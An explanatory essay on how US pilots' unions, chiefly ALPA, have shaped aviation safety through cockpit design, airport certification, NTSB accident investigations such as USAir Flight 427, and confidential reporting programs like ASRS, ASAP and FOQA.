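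The placement of instruments affects how easily pilots can check one against another. In the early 1950s, a pilot who moved between aircraft could find the same gauges in different places. The standard "T" layout puts the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, at the top center of each pilot's panel. Airspeed is to its left, altitude to its right and heading directly below. A pilot flying in cloud can look from the attitude indicator to any of the others and back without searching.

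ALPA says that it developed this layout and promoted it through the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), which approved it in 1956 as the worldwide standard. ALPA had helped to found the federation eight years earlier. IFALPA's approval meant that pilots' unions in many countries wanted the same panel, but it didn't oblige manufacturers to build one. US design rules for airliners now require essentially this arrangement, which is good evidence that the layout works well but weaker evidence that ALPA originated it.

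The union also wanted to influence aircraft before they entered service. In 1955 its representatives visited Boeing, Douglas and Lockheed to discuss the coming jets, and in 1957 Sayen asked federal officials how ALPA's pilots might take part in certifying new airliners. By ALPA's own account, it gained greater participation only after 1981, to offset its defeat when a presidential task force accepted two-pilot crews. If that account is right, the dispute over crew size helped give the union a better view of how manufacturers designed airliners.

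In the late 1980s, Boeing wanted to remove an exit over the wing of the 747, which would have left a long stretch of cabin without a door. ALPA's committee on surviving accidents used its technical knowledge to oppose the change, and in 1989 the FAA limited the distance between exits to 60 feet. ALPA credits its committee with the rule, from which passengers had at least as much to gain as pilots.

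ALPA's relationship with Boeing on the 777 was friendlier. ALPA says that it belonged to the team that designed the cockpit and other parts of the aircraft, and that it shared in the team's 1995 Collier Trophy, a major American aviation award. The award suggests that the project succeeded, but it doesn't show which features the union's pilots changed. Manufacturers can also ignore the advice of pilots they invite onto a design team, and they don't have to invite them onto the next one.

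ALPA makes the broader claim that others have dropped many bad ideas early because they expected the union to object. This is almost impossible to check, though it probably does happen, since companies try to avoid predictable fights. But if a union opposed good ideas, companies would drop those early too, and there would be just as little record of it.

### Airport certification

The FAA certified aircraft, airlines and pilots long before it certified airports, so an airliner that met every federal standard could still land at an airport with poor firefighting equipment. In 1972 the FAA adopted Part 139, a regulation that required airport operators to hold a certificate showing that they met safety standards. ALPA says it had lobbied for this for 30 years. In 1970 Congress had passed a law giving the FAA the power to issue such certificates, so the union was not solely responsible for the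 rule.

ALPA supported the argument with practical work. In 1963, tests in Cleveland that the union had promoted showed that burning cabin materials gave off toxic gases. Vic Hewes, a Delta captain, worked for decades on evacuation and airport firefighting. In 1971, at ALPA's urging, Oakland held what the union calls the world's first airport disaster drill. In 1987, the FAA began requiring full-scale drills every three years.

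Airport certification remained in dispute after it was introduced. In 1980 ALPA's board authorized a nationwide suspension of service over grievances that included airport certification, but the union called it off the following year. In 1991 the FAA ordered airports to replace nonstandard taxiway signs by the start of 1994, to make pilots less likely to taxi onto a runway by mistake. A law passed in 2000 required the FAA to propose certification rules for small airports and authorized $15 million a year to help them comply. ALPA says the law included provisions it had requested. Here airports and taxpayers bore the costs, and the union had little to gain in jobs or pay.

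### Access to aircraft certification

The union's most reliable access is now to the expert panels that write general standards. Craig Boxrucker, an Alaska Airlines captain who won the Air Line Pilots Association's safety prize in 2024, led the union's analysis of how 5G telephone networks might affect critical aircraft systems. According to the union, he has also served on panels at the FAA, ICAO and RTCA, a nonprofit body that advises the FAA on technical standards. Pilots on such panels can raise an operational problem before it becomes part of a standard that many aircraft must meet.

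ALPA has less power when the FAA is deciding whether to certify a particular aircraft. The manufacturer holds the design data, and the FAA makes the decision. A union can offer test pilots, comment on proposed rules and complain in public, but it has no vote and no general right to inspect the manufacturer's work. Its volunteers therefore depend heavily on what the manufacturer and the FAA tell them. For example, Boeing did not tell airline pilots about flight-control software on the 737 MAX until after the first of two fatal crashes.

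## Pilots' unions in accident investigations

The Civil Aeronautics Board blamed the crew of TWA Flight 260 three years before it received Larry DeCelles's evidence about the plane's compass. A pilots' union can now usually present such evidence before the NTSB decides what caused a crash, because the NTSB lets it help collect the facts.

The NTSB borrows experts from organizations that often have a stake in an investigation's result, an arrangement it calls the party system. It does this because it can't employ an expert on every engine and every airline's procedures. The agency has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, according to *The Party System*, an official NTSB outline. It also investigates about 500 accidents a year on railroads, roads, pipelines and water.

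### From notification to probable cause

An airline must notify the NTSB of an accident and preserve the wreckage and records until the agency takes custody of them. Under the investigation rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), NTSB staff first assess the known facts and decide how large the response should be. They then notify the organizations they expect the investigation to affect.

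An NTSB official called the investigator-in-charge runs the investigation and chooses the parties. A party's employees, activities or products must have been connected with the accident, and it must be able to supply qualified technical people. Only the FAA has a right to take part. A pilots' union has a good claim, because its members were flying the aircraft and it has trained investigators, but the investigator-in-charge may leave it out.

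Each party's representatives then sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, unless they work for another federal agency. The form commits them to follow the NTSB's directions and withhold nothing relevant. They also certify that they are taking part to help the safety investigation and not to prepare for a lawsuit, though the form lets them use information from the investigation in a later lawsuit.

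The rules bar anyone who holds a legal position, or who also represents claimants or insurers, from taking part in the investigation. This excludes a lawyer for passengers' families, although the manufacturer that the families may sue can take part. As far as practicable, a party's representative must not have been directly involved in the accident, so a surviving captain can't normally represent the union.

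The investigator-in-charge divides the work among technical groups, each led by an NTSB employee and documenting one aspect of the accident. Union pilots join only the groups where their knowledge is relevant. The NTSB almost never allows parties to bring in outside consultants, so a union that wants to contribute needs its own experts. This is one reason for ALPA to train so many volunteers.

Before leaving the scene, every member of a group signs the group's field notes and can add written objections. The group's chairman later drafts a factual report and sends it to the members for comment. The chairman doesn't need their agreement, but a member who thinks the report is wrong can raise the matter at a technical review meeting. The NTSB puts the finished factual reports in a public file called the docket.

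The parties' role in collecting facts ends there. Each may then submit its own proposed findings, probable cause and safety recommendations, which also go into the docket. NTSB staff do their own analysis and write the report. The agency's five Board members deliberate over the report at a public meeting and decide the probable cause. The parties can't address them during the meeting.

A union can therefore influence which facts the investigators record and can argue its case in a public document, but it has no vote on the cause of the accident.

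In return for being a party to an NTSB investigation, a union must limit what it discloses. Before the NTSB releases information, a party may share it only with people in its own organization who need it to deal with a safety problem. Any other release needs the investigator-in-charge's approval. Parties may not comment publicly on the probable cause until the Board has adopted its final report. The NTSB can suspend or remove a party that breaks these rules, and it can still subpoena evidence from an organization it has removed.

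### What a union adds and what it protects

A union's line pilots can tell engineers where crews depart from the manual and whether a crew's reaction would have made sense from the cockpit. A union can also keep pressing for a change after the investigation ends.

Lindsay Fenwick, a Northwest captain who was vice-chairman of ALPA's accident investigation board, told trainees that "we have not done our job until we have achieved change". ALPA's *Training for Tinkicking and Beyond* reports that his example was an accident in January 1982, when a World Airways DC-10 slid off a slick runway in Boston. Fenwick said that ALPA's part in the investigation led to real improvements in how pilots learn about runway friction. This account of ALPA's success again comes from ALPA, but a different union represented the crew, so ALPA had no members to defend.

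A pilots' union usually has members to defend in an accident investigation, since a surviving pilot's job and license may be at risk. ALPA's *Criminal Liability & Aircraft Accident Investigation* states that the union advises pilots to cooperate fully with investigators and provides a lawyer when pilots give statements.

The NTSB's rules bar lawyers from the union's technical work as a party to an investigation but allow one to accompany the pilot during an interview. Assisting the investigation and representing the pilot are both legitimate, but each gives the union a reason to hope that investigators find a cause other than its member's actions.

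### USAir Flight 427

On September 8, 1994, a USAir Boeing 737-300 was approaching Pittsburgh in clear weather when it flew through the wake of a Boeing 727. The 737 rolled left, stalled and dived into the ground, killing all 132 people aboard.

The investigation found that the rudder, the movable surface on the tail that swings the nose left or right, had moved fully left. The parties broadly agreed on that but not on what had moved it. Either a pilot had held the left pedal down, or the rudder had moved by itself or against the pilot's command. The flight data recorder had stored only 11 kinds of measurement, too few to settle the question.

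Investigators concentrated on the hydraulic unit that moved the rudder. Its control valve had two slides, one inside the other. Tests showed that if the outer slide jammed away from its neutral position and the inner one traveled too far, the rudder could move in the opposite direction from the pedal the pilot pressed.

AVweb's *USAir 427* compared the conclusions that the parties submitted in 1997. ALPA argued that the valve had jammed and driven the rudder fully to the left without a command from the crew. It said the pilots then tried to level the wings with the roll controls, which weren't powerful enough at that speed to overcome a full rudder deflection. ALPA also said the 737 was the only jet transport that relied on a single rudder panel and a single power unit, and it thought the design failed to meet the FAA's current standards.

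Boeing acknowledged that there was no certain proof that the pilots had caused the full left rudder, but called this a plausible explanation that the NTSB had to consider. It also argued that the valve failures found in testing did not apply to Flight 427. In Boeing's view, there wasn't enough evidence by the NTSB's own standards to determine why the rudder had moved.

Norris reported in Flight International that Boeing had spent 75,000 hours of engineering work supporting its position. Boeing had also flown a test in which the crew recovered from a full rudder input at what it believed was the accident aircraft's speed. The test crew knew what was about to happen, and Ken Higgins, Boeing's vice president of flight operations, admitted that such a test couldn't reproduce surprise.

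The airline, by then called US Airways, sided with its pilots, saying they had reacted correctly given what they knew. It also said Boeing had never told airlines about the speed below which the roll controls couldn't counter a full rudder deflection. The FAA's submission listed unanswered questions and took no position on the cause.

The parties also disagreed about computer simulations. In June 1996 the crew of another 737, Eastwind Flight 517, had regained control after a similar upset near Richmond, Virginia. NTSB staff reproduced the plane's recorded movements by assuming a jammed valve. Boeing reproduced them by assuming a pilot's rudder input together with a fault in the yaw damper, a device that makes small automatic rudder corrections. ALPA conceded in an addendum to its submission that both versions fit the data. It preferred the NTSB's because, to match the data, the rudder had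 to move at the rate a jammed valve would have produced.

The NTSB announced its decision on March 24, 1999, after what it called the longest aviation accident investigation in its history. It concluded that the pilot had probably pressed the right pedal in response to the wake, and that the rudder had most likely moved left because of a jammed valve. It thought the same failure had probably caused the Eastwind upset and the 1991 crash of United Flight 585 in Colorado Springs, which it had been unable to explain.

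Boeing still rejected the idea of a rudder reversal, telling reporters that its own investigation had found no physical evidence of one (Los Angeles Times, 1999). The Board had answered that objection in its findings, which the FAA has republished, by explaining that the valve could have jammed without leaving any obvious mark.

Because the mark was missing, the Board had to compare explanations. The NTSB's full report, *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999), analyzes the crew's behavior under both a rudder reversal and a pilot input. It also includes studies of the pilots' speech and breathing by specialists from NASA, a US Navy laboratory and the Interstate Aviation Committee, none of whom worked for a party to the investigation.

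ALPA was right about the rudder, as far as anyone can tell. But a pilots' union has a strong interest in a mechanical explanation whether or not it is true, so being right once is weak evidence that its judgment is reliable. ALPA's theory also depended heavily on failures that the joint investigation had discovered.

ALPA probably contributed most by making it hard to treat pilot error as the default explanation. Boeing also contributed by recommending crew training in recovery from violent upsets and improvements to the 737's rudder system. The Board took up both subjects but went further than Boeing, asking the FAA to require a reliable backup for the rudder's power unit on every 737.

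### USAir Flight 5050

On September 20, 1989, the first officer of USAir Flight 5050, a Boeing 737-400, felt the aircraft drift left as he began the takeoff from New York's LaGuardia Airport. The crew abandoned the takeoff too late to stop on the runway, and the aircraft went into the East River. Both pilots survived, but two passengers died.

The next day, NTSB officials said the cockpit voice recorder gave no indication of why the crew had aborted the takeoff. The pilots could presumably explain, but declined to talk to investigators until they had consulted attorneys and representatives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jet's Cockpit Recorder Gives Investigators No Answers to Aborted New York Takeoff*.

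The accident happened late on a Wednesday. On Friday, investigators questioned the pilots for five hours before both men gave urine samples for drug and alcohol tests. The law did not require pilots to take such tests after a crash. The Los Angeles Times' *USAir Probe Turns to Mechanical Failure* reported that the head of the FAA, James Busey, had reacted angrily to the delay, and quoted another official calling the failure to volunteer promptly "inexcusable". ALPA had defended the pilots in a statement on Friday, but on Saturday it didn't respond to the criticism about testing.

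Pilots have good reasons to want a lawyer, since they may be injured or in shock and a careless sentence could end their careers. But memories fade; and alcohol leaves the body within hours, so a test on Friday was little help in determining whether anyone had been drinking on Wednesday night. The delay could also have hurt the pilots, because a prompt negative test would have protected them from suspicion.

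A union that is a party to an NTSB investigation has promised to withhold nothing, but its members also pay it to protect them. These obligations can conflict when the NTSB needs to interview a pilot quickly, because the pilot's lawyer must serve the pilot, who may be better off waiting.

### UPS Flight 1354

Unions can also break the rules by saying too much. In August 2013 a UPS Airbus A300 cargo aircraft crashed on approach to Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. The NTSB admitted UPS and its pilots' union, the Independent Pilots Association (IPA), as parties to the investigation.

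The crash was relevant to one of the IPA's political aims, which was to end cargo airlines' exemption from the FAA's new rest rules for pilots. On August 13, 2014, the union issued a press release calling for the change and citing the crew's fatigue in the Birmingham crash. UPS replied on a trade publication's website that the facts of the accident did not support changing the rules for cargo crews, Air Cargo Next reported.

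The NTSB had not yet decided the cause, and neither UPS nor the pilots' union had consulted it. On August 25 it removed both from the investigation (Claims Journal, 2014). In its letter to the union, the NTSB said that the statements about fatigue prejudged its findings. In remarks quoted in AVweb's *NTSB Bars UPS And Pilots Union From Investigation*, acting chairman Christopher Hart argued that publicity by one party could reflect its bias and put the others at a disadvantage, which would make them less willing to take part.

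UPS protested that it had been defending its brand and correcting the facts. "It doesn't matter who started it", Hart said, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

Hart had a good argument. If one side can campaign about an unfinished investigation, the other has to reply, and soon both are defending public positions. The rule also left the IPA free to campaign about fatigue in general.

But the punishment probably came too late to harm either side much. The NTSB had held its investigative hearing in February, so the parties had presumably already contributed most of what they knew. A union near the end of an investigation may reasonably value publicity more than its remaining access.

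The NTSB has also punished other kinds of party. It removed the air traffic controllers' union from its investigation of a 2009 collision over the Hudson River because of the union's public statements. AVweb's *NTSB’s Snit Fit*, an opinion piece, called the public quarrel discouraging and embarrassing.

In June 2024 a Boeing executive gave reporters unreleased information about the door plug that had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 that January, and suggested possible causes. In *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024), the NTSB announced that Boeing would remain a party to the investigation but would lose access to the information that investigators produced and the right to question other participants at the hearing.

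Boeing remained a party to the investigation but lost much of what makes that status useful. Its penalty was formally lighter than the IPA's, but it came only about six months after the accident and before the hearing, so it may have harmed Boeing more.

### Conflicts of interest and the 2017 rule

The NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, asked the research organization RAND to examine how the agency investigated major accidents. Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) judged in *Safety in the Skies* that the party system works well under most circumstances. They also thought the parties' conflicts of interest were inherent in the system and could damage an investigation's integrity or make the public doubt it.

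One reply is that parties with opposed interests check one another. The pilots' union has a reason to find a weakness in the rudder that Boeing overlooks, and Boeing has a reason to point out a pilot's mistake that the union ignores. The USAir 427 investigation supports this argument, since the Board received strong cases for both a rudder fault and a pilot's mistake.

The parties to an investigation check each other only where their interests are opposed. USAir and its pilots both benefited from a mechanical explanation for the crash of Flight 427. None of the parties represented the passengers, and the FAA took part in an investigation that raised questions about its own approval of the 737. The parties also have unequal resources, so a union can dispute a manufacturer's 75,000 hours of engineering work but can't repeat it.

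The NTSB therefore needs to be able to test the parties' claims for itself. Lebow and colleagues found that a lack of training, equipment and facilities seriously threatened the agency's ability to lead investigations. A weak investigator would have to rely more on whichever party had the most data, usually the manufacturer.

In 2017 the NTSB revised its investigation rules for the first time in 20 years. Its *Investigation Procedures* (2017) describes the revision as an update based on experience, following a review that two presidential orders had encouraged. The revision kept the party system and still let the investigator-in-charge choose the parties, but it made several changes that matter to a pilots' union.

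A rule change limited the role of the lawyer or union official who accompanies a pilot to an interview. The old rule allowed a witness to be "accompanied, represented, or advised". The new one allows a single representative, who may support and counsel the witness but may not add to the testimony or argue for the interests of the witness's other affiliations. Investigators may remove a representative who does either. The change makes it harder for a union to use a pilot's interview to advance its own case.

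The new rules also list withholding information as a ground for suspending or removing a party. The party agreement already forbade it, but the regulation had not previously listed it as a ground.

A third change makes removal more serious. Under the older text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), any organization involved in an accident could submit proposed findings, whether or not it was a party. Under that wording, the IPA could still have sent the Board its analysis of the Birmingham crash after its removal. Now only parties may submit findings, so a union that speaks out too early risks losing the chance to propose findings on the cause.

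### UPS Flight 2976

The IPA was again a party to the investigation of the next fatal UPS crash. On November 4, 2025, the left engine and the pylon that held it separated from the wing of a UPS MD-11F cargo aircraft during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three crew members and 11 people on the ground, and another person on the ground died of injuries 51 days later.

The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* lists seven parties to the investigation: the FAA, UPS, Boeing, the Independent Pilots Association, the engine maker GE Aerospace, the Teamsters' airline division and the equipment supplier Collins Aerospace. Investigators found fatigue cracks all the way around part of a bearing that helped attach the pylon to the wing.

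In February 2011 Boeing told airlines about four earlier failures of this part on three aircraft. It had concluded that such a failure would not endanger a flight. Boeing recommended fitting a new design when a bearing needed replacing, but it did not prohibit the old one.

The NTSB set out to review how UPS had used Boeing's letter in its maintenance program, and what Boeing and the FAA had written to each other about the problem. It was therefore examining the conduct of three parties to its own investigation. But excluding them would have made the work harder, because they knew the most about the aircraft's design, maintenance and approval.

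The IPA has no obvious reason to be lenient with any of the three. Its interests are probably close to those of people living near the airport, at least while the evidence points to a broken part rather than the crew. But until the Board adopts its final report, the union can't tell them publicly what it thinks caused the crash.

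## Confidential reporting: ASRS, ASAP and flight data

An airliner can come close to disaster and still land normally, and often only the crew knows. In 1954 ALPA's president, Clarence Sayen, warned airlines in the union's news bulletin that pilots weren't reporting such events properly because the airline or the government might discipline them. He proposed immunity for pilots who came forward.

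This account comes from the Air Line Pilots Association, but the government said much the same two years later. In its special regulation *Voluntary Pilot Report of Near Mid-Air ("Near-Miss") Collision* (1956), the Civil Aeronautics Board blamed fear of punishment for the patchy response to the industry's anonymous reporting programs. It thought making reports compulsory would be futile, because in many near misses at least one pilot had broken a rule and would not report it.

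### Early reporting programs

A regulator can offer a pilot confidentiality, meaning it won't use the pilot's report as evidence. It can also offer a waiver, meaning it won't impose a penalty even if it learns of the violation from somebody else. Much of the later argument was about whether pilots also needed the waiver.

The board's 1956 program offered only confidentiality, and it lasted until July 1959, when the newly created FAA withdrew that protection. According to the FAA's *Voluntary Pilot Report of Near Mid-Air ("Near-Miss") Collision* (1959), the board by then thought that more reports would only repeat what it already knew. The FAA also had its own new program, in which field staff investigated each near miss and could recommend enforcement.

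In 1960 the FAA tried having pilots report near misses to an intermediary, the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation. Under this program, called Project Scan, the foundation was to analyze the reports and send the FAA only statistical summaries. ALPA endorsed the project and hoped it would grow into a general reporting system, but the FAA had planned it to run for just six months.

The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) offered much more generous terms. The agency conceded that many incidents were probably going unreported because people feared enforcement. For one year, it promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near miss, even if its own investigation found a violation.

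*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law review article, reports that the FAA revoked the immunity after about a year. Reports then fell dramatically, and the agency abandoned the program in 1971. Some participants also believed that the FAA had manipulated or omitted the data they had given it. The account of the collapse came from a supporter of immunity, and a single program can't prove that immunity was why people had reported. But pilots had now twice seen the government offer them protection and then withdraw it.

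### TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. The Boeing 727 hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people aboard died.

Investigators found that a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. The United pilots told their airline, which warned its other pilots. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing such a warning to other airlines. *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, adds that United had reported the incident and that the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information.

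The NTSB recommended a national reporting system, and in April 1975 the FAA started one and ran it itself. Most aviation organizations opposed it. The FAA then asked NASA to receive and analyze the reports. NASA does research on aviation but can't fine a pilot or suspend a license, so it could use a pilot's admission of error only to learn from it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work under NASA on April 15, 1976.

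By then the FAA had asked the main aviation organizations, including ALPA and the air traffic controllers' union, to recommend the system to their members. They agreed after the FAA made small changes, such as keeping airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database. That concession helped companies more than pilots, and it must have made a fault in a particular aircraft harder to spot.

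ALPA calls itself a principal proponent of ASRS and says it helped to show the need for such a system during the TWA investigation. It had wanted something similar for two decades, but a government task force of senior pilots had also recommended incident reporting, and NASA researchers were already studying human error in aviation. The unions' role in getting people to use the system is easier to confirm. A NASA paper, *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, attributes the system's wide acceptance largely to the members of its advisory committee, who promoted it to their unions and associations. ALPA has had a seat on that committee from the beginning.

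### How NASA handles a report

Anyone can file an ASRS report, on paper or online. The form has an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA staff first look for evidence of a crime or an accident. The FAA's current guidance, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), requires NASA to send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached. NASA therefore tells people not to send it such reports.

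With any other report, an analyst may telephone the reporter for details. NASA then stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Analysts delete anything in the text that could identify the people involved. After that, NASA cannot tell the FAA who filed the report. Federal regulations bar the FAA from using ASRS reports in enforcement, except for information about crimes and accidents. The FAA states that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

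The pilot keeps the returned strip because it is the evidence needed for the waiver. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as a controller, it can still investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the competence or qualifications to fly;
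- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of the rules during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The waiver therefore covers an honest mistake, such as flying through an assigned altitude, but not a decision to ignore a rule. It also doesn't keep the mistake out of the FAA's records. A pilot who relies on it once may have no protection for the next five years.

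### The fight over the waiver in 1979

The waiver was originally much broader. If anyone reported an incident to NASA in time, the FAA waived punishment for everyone involved in it. The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether a report existed, and closed the case if one did.

In March 1979 FAA administrator Langhorne Bond announced that he would end the waiver but keep the reports confidential. He said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 and that the waiver had blocked another 116. On those figures, the waiver had blocked about a quarter of the agency's cases. He also said that at least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

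John O'Donnell, ALPA's president, responded that no pilot would describe an incident in detail only to have the FAA build a case against him. Eisenbraun points out that O'Donnell misread the proposal, because the FAA still wouldn't have seen the reports. The misreading was convenient for ALPA, and understandable for pilots who remembered the near-miss study. If enough pilots had believed it, they would have stopped reporting regardless of the actual rule.

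Representative John Burton, whose House subcommittee oversaw the FAA, examined Bond's evidence. He found that in about 28% of the blocked cases the FAA hadn't asked NASA within the 45 days, and that another 40% involved deficiencies in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. John Winant, who chaired the ASRS advisory committee, cited a sample of about 3,300 FAA inquiries from 1978, of which only 175 concerned an incident reported to NASA.

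Both sides' numbers could be right. The waiver mattered to only a small proportion of reports, but the FAA brought so few cases against airline pilots that the waiver could still have blocked a large share of them.

Every major aviation group opposed Bond, and after a hearing in April he agreed to work out new terms with the advisory committee. The compromise limited the waiver to the person who filed the report and required proof of filing. The FAA could finish its investigations and record its findings. In return, it wrote the confidentiality of the reports into federal regulations. The compromise also denied the waiver to repeat offenders. According to ALPA's history, this meant anyone with a violation in the past five years, which is the rule today, but Eisenbraun describes a stricter version that counted any violation since the program began in 1975.

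Supporters of the original waiver had warned that weakening it might reduce the number of reports. ASRS was receiving more than 5,000 a year in 1979. By 1997 it was receiving about 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). The narrower waiver evidently did no lasting harm to the volume, though nobody knows what would have happened if Bond had abolished the waiver.

### Reporting to the airline: ASAP

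The ASRS waiver applies only to the FAA. Sayen had also complained about discipline by airlines, and a pilot's employer can still punish a mistake that the pilot has reported to NASA. NASA can't arrange extra training for the pilot because it has discarded the pilot's name.

An Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) deals with both problems inside a single airline. Part of the inspiration came from a program that British Airways developed with the British pilots' union, which served as a model for American airlines (Duke, 2001, *A Long-Standing, Successful Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

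An ASAP begins with a written agreement between the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA. The agreement sets out who can report, how soon they must do it, and what protection they get. A pilot's report goes to the airline's program and then to an event review committee with one member from each party.

The committee first decides whether it can accept the report. It excludes reports involving crimes, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety, as well as drug and alcohol use, for which pilots have separate treatment programs. If it accepts the report, it works out what went wrong and what to do about it. The members decide by consensus, which means each of them can accept the result even if they don't think it is the best one. If they can't agree on how to handle an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides.

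Suppose a controller clears a flight to descend to 12,000 feet. The first officer sets 11,000 feet in the autopilot by mistake, and the captain, who is talking to a flight attendant, confirms the setting without really looking at it. The controller notices when the aircraft has reached 11,400 feet. No other aircraft is nearby, and the crew climb back to 12,000.

Both pilots file ASAP reports after landing. The FAA may already know about the error from air traffic control, but the committee accepts the reports because it finds nothing criminal or deliberate. It then asks why both pilots missed the same wrong number. It might agree that the pilots should review altitude procedures with an instructor, and recommend that the airline tell its crews not to talk to the cabin while changing altitude.

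Once the pilots finish the training, the committee closes the case, and the FAA imposes no penalty. A pilot who refuses the training can lose the program's protection, and the FAA can then reopen the case. The airline may send a copy of each report to ASRS so other airlines can learn from the mistake.

The union has more influence here than in an NTSB investigation, where it has no vote. Its member on the committee can object to a corrective action that looks like punishment, and can also tell a frightened pilot that cooperating is safe. The pilot is more likely to believe that from the union than from a manager.

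ASAP's reliance on an agreement is also a weakness, because it could draw the safety program into labor disputes. An ASAP for unionized pilots needs the union's signature, which ASRS doesn't. If the union thinks that managers are punishing people for what they report, it can refuse to renew the agreement. It could also threaten not to renew to put pressure on the airline in a dispute over discipline, and managers could try to bargain with the program's protections.

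The NASA paper *ASRS* lists further weaknesses of reporting systems that belong to one company. Pilots may be less candid, and worries about legal liability can distort the inquiry. The company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad. If it doesn't share its reports, other airlines learn nothing from them, which was the problem with United's warning in 1974. Most ASAPs supported sharing their data with ASRS when NASA published the paper, around 2002.

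### Flight data and the union gatekeeper

Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) can detect events that pilots didn't notice and so couldn't report. The airline routinely collects recorded data from ordinary flights, and software searches it for events such as an approach that was too fast or a descent that was too steep. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Aviation Safety* (1998), on early American efforts to introduce FOQA, includes a chart of where the results can go. They are useful to an airline's training and maintenance departments, and also to airports and manufacturers.

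Flight data lets an airline monitor pilots' work closely, and the airline could easily use it to find people to discipline. FOQA programs therefore separate the data from the pilots' names. Analysts can see that a flight approached a certain runway too fast, but not who was flying. Only a "gatekeeper", normally a pilot from the union, can connect the data to a crew.

If the analysts want to know why an approach went wrong, the gatekeeper calls the pilots and asks. The pilots might say that air traffic control kept them too high for too long. The gatekeeper passes the explanation to the analysts without the pilots' names. If several crews give the same explanation at the same airport, the problem is probably with the approach rather than the pilots.

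FAA rules also prevent the agency from using data from an approved FOQA program to punish pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

The gatekeeper protects members and can get information that the recorder doesn't contain. But the arrangement gives one union pilot a lot of responsibility. If the same captain keeps making dangerous approaches, the gatekeeper may be the only person who can see the pattern, and also belongs to the union that represents that captain. Whether passengers benefit depends on the gatekeeper's willingness to have an awkward conversation with the captain and, if that fails, on what the airline and union have agreed to do next.

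Many pilots would rather not have this monitoring, so ALPA's acceptance of it counts in the union's favor. But the union also gained a good deal of control over the data, so some self-interest was involved.

### Evidence that reporting prevents accidents

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976, according to NASA. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts to organizations that could correct a hazard. Other industries, including railroads and health care, have copied the idea, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a reporting system for harm from AI.

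Some of the alerts clearly led to fixes. In one early case, a pilot was flying by sight toward Las Vegas on a moonless night. A controller told him he could descend to 3,500 feet and then gave him a heading. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning it was 4,800 feet. His was the second such report, and NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas. In 1979 another alert led a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick when wet.

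NASA also says ASRS played a considerable part in the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight. But it acknowledges that the number of accidents ASRS has prevented is "unknowable". Airlines also adopted better warning systems and training over the same decades, so nobody can isolate the effect of ASRS.

The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. A rise could mean that flying has become more dangerous, that pilots trust the system more, or that filing has become easier. The 1979 compromise gave pilots a reason to file more, because each pilot in a crew now needed a separate report to get the waiver. Airlines that send NASA copies of their internal reports also add to the total.

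The mix of reporters also changes with the incentives. In the late 1970s controllers filed about 44% of ASRS reports. In February 2026 they filed 266 of 8,846, or 3%. Controllers now have a separate program with its own protections, so the fall is weak evidence of how often they see something go wrong. For similar reasons NASA warns against treating voluntary reports as a representative sample. They can show that a problem exists and help explain it, but they can't show how common it is.

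ASRS may also receive more reports than it can use. InvestigateWest, a news organization, reported that the public database contains only 20% of the reports people file and that NASA describes the staff as small and underfunded. Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, told AOPA that the program's budget had been flat since 1997. Additional reports may therefore bring smaller benefits if analysts have less time for each one.

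The case for these programs is good, even without a figure for lives saved. They have found specific hazards before anyone died from them, at low cost, and the failure to share United's warning in 1974 shows what can happen without them. A claim that ASRS, ASAP or FOQA has reduced the accident rate by any particular amount would be harder to justify.

### Immunity and unsafe pilots

Bond said in 1979, "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another." A passenger might well agree. If a controller sees a pilot break a rule, it isn't obvious why the pilot should avoid a penalty by sending a form to NASA.

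Pilots' motives for filing don't matter much, because a pilot who files out of self-interest can still describe a confusing chart accurately. AOPA's article calls it a myth that most people file for the immunity, since about 42% of reports don't involve an infraction. But the other 58% may, and some of those reporters surely had their licenses in mind.

The exclusions address more of the objection, because pilots who were reckless or have shown a lack of competence can't use the waiver. A suspension is unlikely to stop a pilot who makes an honest mistake from making another, because the first was unintentional. A penalty might make some people more careful, but it would also keep others from reporting their mistakes.

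A pilot who is not very good is a harder problem. They could make repeated inadvertent mistakes that nobody else notices and report every one to NASA. ASRS analysts could learn from each report, but they couldn't tell that the reports came from the same person, because the identifying details would have been removed. The five-year limit wouldn't help, since it affects only pilots the FAA has already caught.

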